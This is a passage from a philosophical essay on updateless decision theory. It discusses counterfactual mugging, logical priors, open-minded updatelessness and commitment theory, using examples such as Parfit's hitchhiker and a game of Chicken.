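One argument for updateless choice is that it is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent that chooses this way has no reason to wish it would choose differently later. Other agents may have such a reason. Buchak's cautious agent, for example, would pay a fee to stop itself from abandoning its plan. Before Omega's toss, an agent that always acts on its latest information would give up to $4,950 to make itself pay on tails. Yudkowsky notes that an AI able to rewrite its own code could easily bind its later choices. If it foresaw a problem like Newcomb's, it would turn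 itself into a one-boxer.

Another argument comes from the value of commitments. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who can predict what it will do. The researcher has a computer virus that will cost the AI at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The virus would also hurt the researcher, so the researcher will release it only if the AI is almost certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the AI at least $50 million, but if the AI is the kind that refuses, the researcher never releases the virus.

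Philosophers have debated whether it can be rational to stick to a plan that one would now prefer to drop. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that it can. Some compare ways of deliberating and defend acts that result from a beneficial one, even when the agent would prefer another act. This is easiest to accept when the agent actually made the plan. Updateless choice goes further by requiring agents to keep to plans they never made, on the grounds that they would have made them.

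The usual objection is that the $4,950 is an average over two cases, and the agent knows which one it is in. The average supports paying only if the $10,000 the agent would have received in the other case still matters, which is what the argument was supposed to show. The objection is stronger when the stakes are higher. Suppose Omega asks for the agent's hand instead of $100, and would have saved the agent's life if the coin had landed the other way. An agent whose life was never in danger may find it hard to see why it should give up a hand.

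Demski answers that we study decision theory to work out how to act in future. When we consider counterfactual mugging, both results of the toss are part of the problem. If there had never been any chance of heads, Omega would just be a stranger asking for $100, which is a different problem. So the best way to act is the one that does best over both results. He compares losing the hand with risking serious harm to save someone who would have done the same for us.

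This is a good answer for someone deciding now how to behave later. It is less convincing for someone who has never thought about such problems and is already facing Omega. Demski would probably reply, as he does about one-shot decisions, that nobody reaches a problem without any history. But that history may not have included anything like this policy.

A variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma avoids the disputed average. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other result. Agents that always pay gain $9,900 either way, and agents that always refuse gain nothing. So even someone who cares only about the actual world has a reason to want to be an agent that pays. This doesn't show that paying is right in the original problem, where an agent that pays on tails ends up $100 poorer.

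A logical coin adds another difficulty. A reader of Slepnev's post pointed out that an ordinary observation tells an agent which of several possible worlds it is in, but a calculation can show that some of those worlds were never possible. The reader therefore leaned towards not paying. Another reader doubted that logical ignorance is so different from ordinary ignorance about the world, and imagined a safe that opens only for someone who has solved a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe is ordinary ignorance, but the agent could find out just by calculating.

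For most lost bets, the choice of moment makes no difference. Nobody predicted what the coin bettor would do, so planning sensibly beforehand would have led to the same choice as thinking sensibly at the time.

### How much the agent should forget

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Demski calls choosing an earlier state a basic problem with updateless decision theory: "which prior? How much information should we use / not use?" A prior is the set of credences an agent starts from. Demski also doubts that real agents have a prior, because they may just go through a series of partly coherent belief states.

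For the ordinary coin, the obvious moment to choose is just before the toss. With a digit of pi, the agent may have gone through several stages of reasoning, and the verdict depends on which stage we choose.

| What the agent has worked out | Credence in "odd" | Value of being an agent that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this digit | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| A check that is right 80% of the time reported "even" | 0.2 | $1,920 |
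| A check that is right 99.5% of the time reported "even" | 0.005 | −$49.50 |
| A proof that the digit is even | 0 | −$100 |

Paying is the better policy as long as the credence in "odd" is above about 1%. Anyone defending a particular payment therefore has to explain why the agent should rely on the knowledge in the first or second row rather than the third.

Going back as far as possible leads to strange results. Slepnev suggests that an AI may need a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical claims and have to keep using it even after an answer became as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4, a conclusion he calls startling. Most people who know that the second decimal of pi is 4 can remember not knowing it. If Omega asked them for $100 because that digit is even, few would think they owed the money just because they would have accepted the gamble at age six. But the principle of choosing from an earlier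 state doesn't, on its own, give us a reason to treat this digit differently from the millionth.

The earliest credences may also be bad. A logical inductor's prices can take any values in the first days, so there is no reason to trust them. If an agent started out 90% sure of "odd" for every remote digit, regarded the digits as unrelated and always chose by those initial credences, it would keep accepting bad bets on them however many it lost. The state we choose therefore has to be late enough that the agent's credences are reasonable but early enough that the agent hasn't found the answer, and for some facts there may be no such state.

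How Omega chose the digit also matters. If it looked up the digits first and picked an even one, the agent never had a chance of winning $10,000, and the offer was like the one from the stranger with the sealed pack of cards. If Omega cheats this way with probability q, being an agent that pays is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) − $100 × q. This is positive unless q is above 98%, because the prize is so much larger than the payment. With a prize of $150, refusing would be the better policy if q were above 20%.

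*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a further problem for agents that never change their prior. A week after the first mugging, Omega returns and asks for money again, based on the same coin toss. Judged by what the agent knew before the toss, the second payment looks just as good as the first. If Omega returns every week, the agent will have paid $5,200 after a year. The agent was unlucky only once, but each week it puts another $100 on a toss whose result it already knows.

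In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski says it is reasonable to think that updateless choice is "doomed" and that we need another way to explain why an agent should pay, and that he has sometimes thought so himself. When he considers how far one person's vote is linked to other people's, he asks how much the link would grow if he forgot "some" of what he knows. He calls this method ad hoc and gives no rule for how much to forget.

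### Changing the prior without fully updating

*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short definition that Demski edited in May 2026, says that in some senses updateless decision theory does not learn. Open-minded versions are meant to fix this by letting agents change some of their probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) apply the idea to possibilities an agent has never considered. Their example is a game of Chicken, in which Alice and a predictor drive towards each other and each must dare or swerve. The predictor moves first, after working out how Alice will respond. Alice scores 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash. She decides in advance always to dare, because a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve.

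The predictor then dares. Only now does it occur to Alice that some predictors may be crazy and dare whatever she does. She has three ways to respond:

- She can update fully on what she sees. The predictor has dared, so swerving saves her 9 points. But if she is disposed to reason like this, normal predictors will always dare against her.
- She can be closed-minded and keep to her original plan. If the predictor is crazy, they crash.
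- She can be open-minded and ask what plan she should have made at the start, had she thought of crazy predictors then. If she should have given them a probability of one-half, always daring was worth −5 and swerving after the predictor dares was worth −1, so she swerves. If their probability should have been below 10%, she dares.

Open-minded agents therefore ignore what they have learned about which case they are in, but correct a prior that left something out. Someone who pays in counterfactual mugging could use the same distinction. They would not refuse because they learned that the digit is even, but they could refuse if they realised for the first time that Omega might choose its digits dishonestly.

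But others can exploit an open-minded agent. If a normal predictor knows that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can dare just to make her think of them. She then scores −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always avoid this kind of exploitation and be best by the agent's revised prior. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

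They leave open how to choose logical priors and whether to update on logical evidence, and suggest Pettigrew's framework as one way to handle logical possibilities an agent has overlooked. But it is hard to tell a correction to the prior from ordinary learning. Suppose an agent discovers a fast new method for calculating digits of pi. It has become aware of something it had never considered, and a second later it can know the digit. If this discovery counts as a correction to the prior, the agent may refuse to pay, for the very reason that updateless choice was supposed to exclude.

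### Commitments that the agent really made

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied (2026) proposes treating the two moments separately. Decision theory would cover which choices are rational, and commitment theory would cover how we should bind our future selves to act irrationally. He recommends making the "great commitment" to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

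Schmied's easiest example is Parfit's hitchhiker. Someone is dying in the desert, and a near-perfect predictor will drive them to the city only if it predicts that they will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once they reach the cash machine, paying gains them nothing. But people who wouldn't pay at that point are left in the desert. Schmied's hitchhiker thinks paying is irrational but feels bound to do it, and survives because of that.

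A harder example is based on a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe has to take one of two boxes. The right box holds a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. A predictor put a real bomb in the left box if it predicted that the person would take the right box on seeing a bomb in the left one. Otherwise, it put nothing in the left box. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The person sees a real bomb in the left box.

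A person who had committed beforehand to taking the left-hand box would almost certainly have found it empty. If eight billion people faced this choice once a second, we should expect one of them to find the bomb and die about every four million years. Someone who cares even slightly about the cleaning might accept that risk. Schmied imagines a person who accepted it and now stands in front of the bomb. The person concludes, "Sometimes you just get unlucky," takes the left-hand box and burns to death.

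Judged by what the person knew when they made the commitment, the death was extremely bad luck. But by the time they had to choose, they could see the bomb and could have avoided it by accepting a few hours of cleaning. Under Schmied's framing, a judge can accept both verdicts by calling the commitment wise and the act irrational. That seems more plausible than calling the death a rational choice, though it leaves open what the person in front of the bomb should do.

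In a reply to a reader, Schmied agrees with those who consider the seemingly irrational act correct. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his summary of a series that includes the essay on commitment, he writes that the full theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and that he will argue for them. One such commitment would be that the worlds the agent does not see are in some sense real. Some people may find this believable for an ordinary coin, but it is much harder to believe that there is a world in which the millionth digit of pi is different.

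A specific commitment at least gives the judge a definite moment. If an agent promised on 1 March to pay whenever the digit turned out to be even, we can ask what it had worked out by then. The great commitment gives no such moment, because "whatever it would have been good to have committed to" depends on how much the agent is supposed to have known at the time. Schmied leaves those details for later and doubts that the open-minded approach will supply them.

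Some agents have never committed to anything. Suppose someone switches on a new program that already contains a proof that the digit is even, and Omega immediately asks it for $100. The program was never uncertain about the digit, so any earlier uncertainty was the programmer's. If the programmer was unsure of the digit and would have gained by writing a program that pays, we can criticise the programmer for writing one that refuses, but it is much less clear that the program made a mistake.
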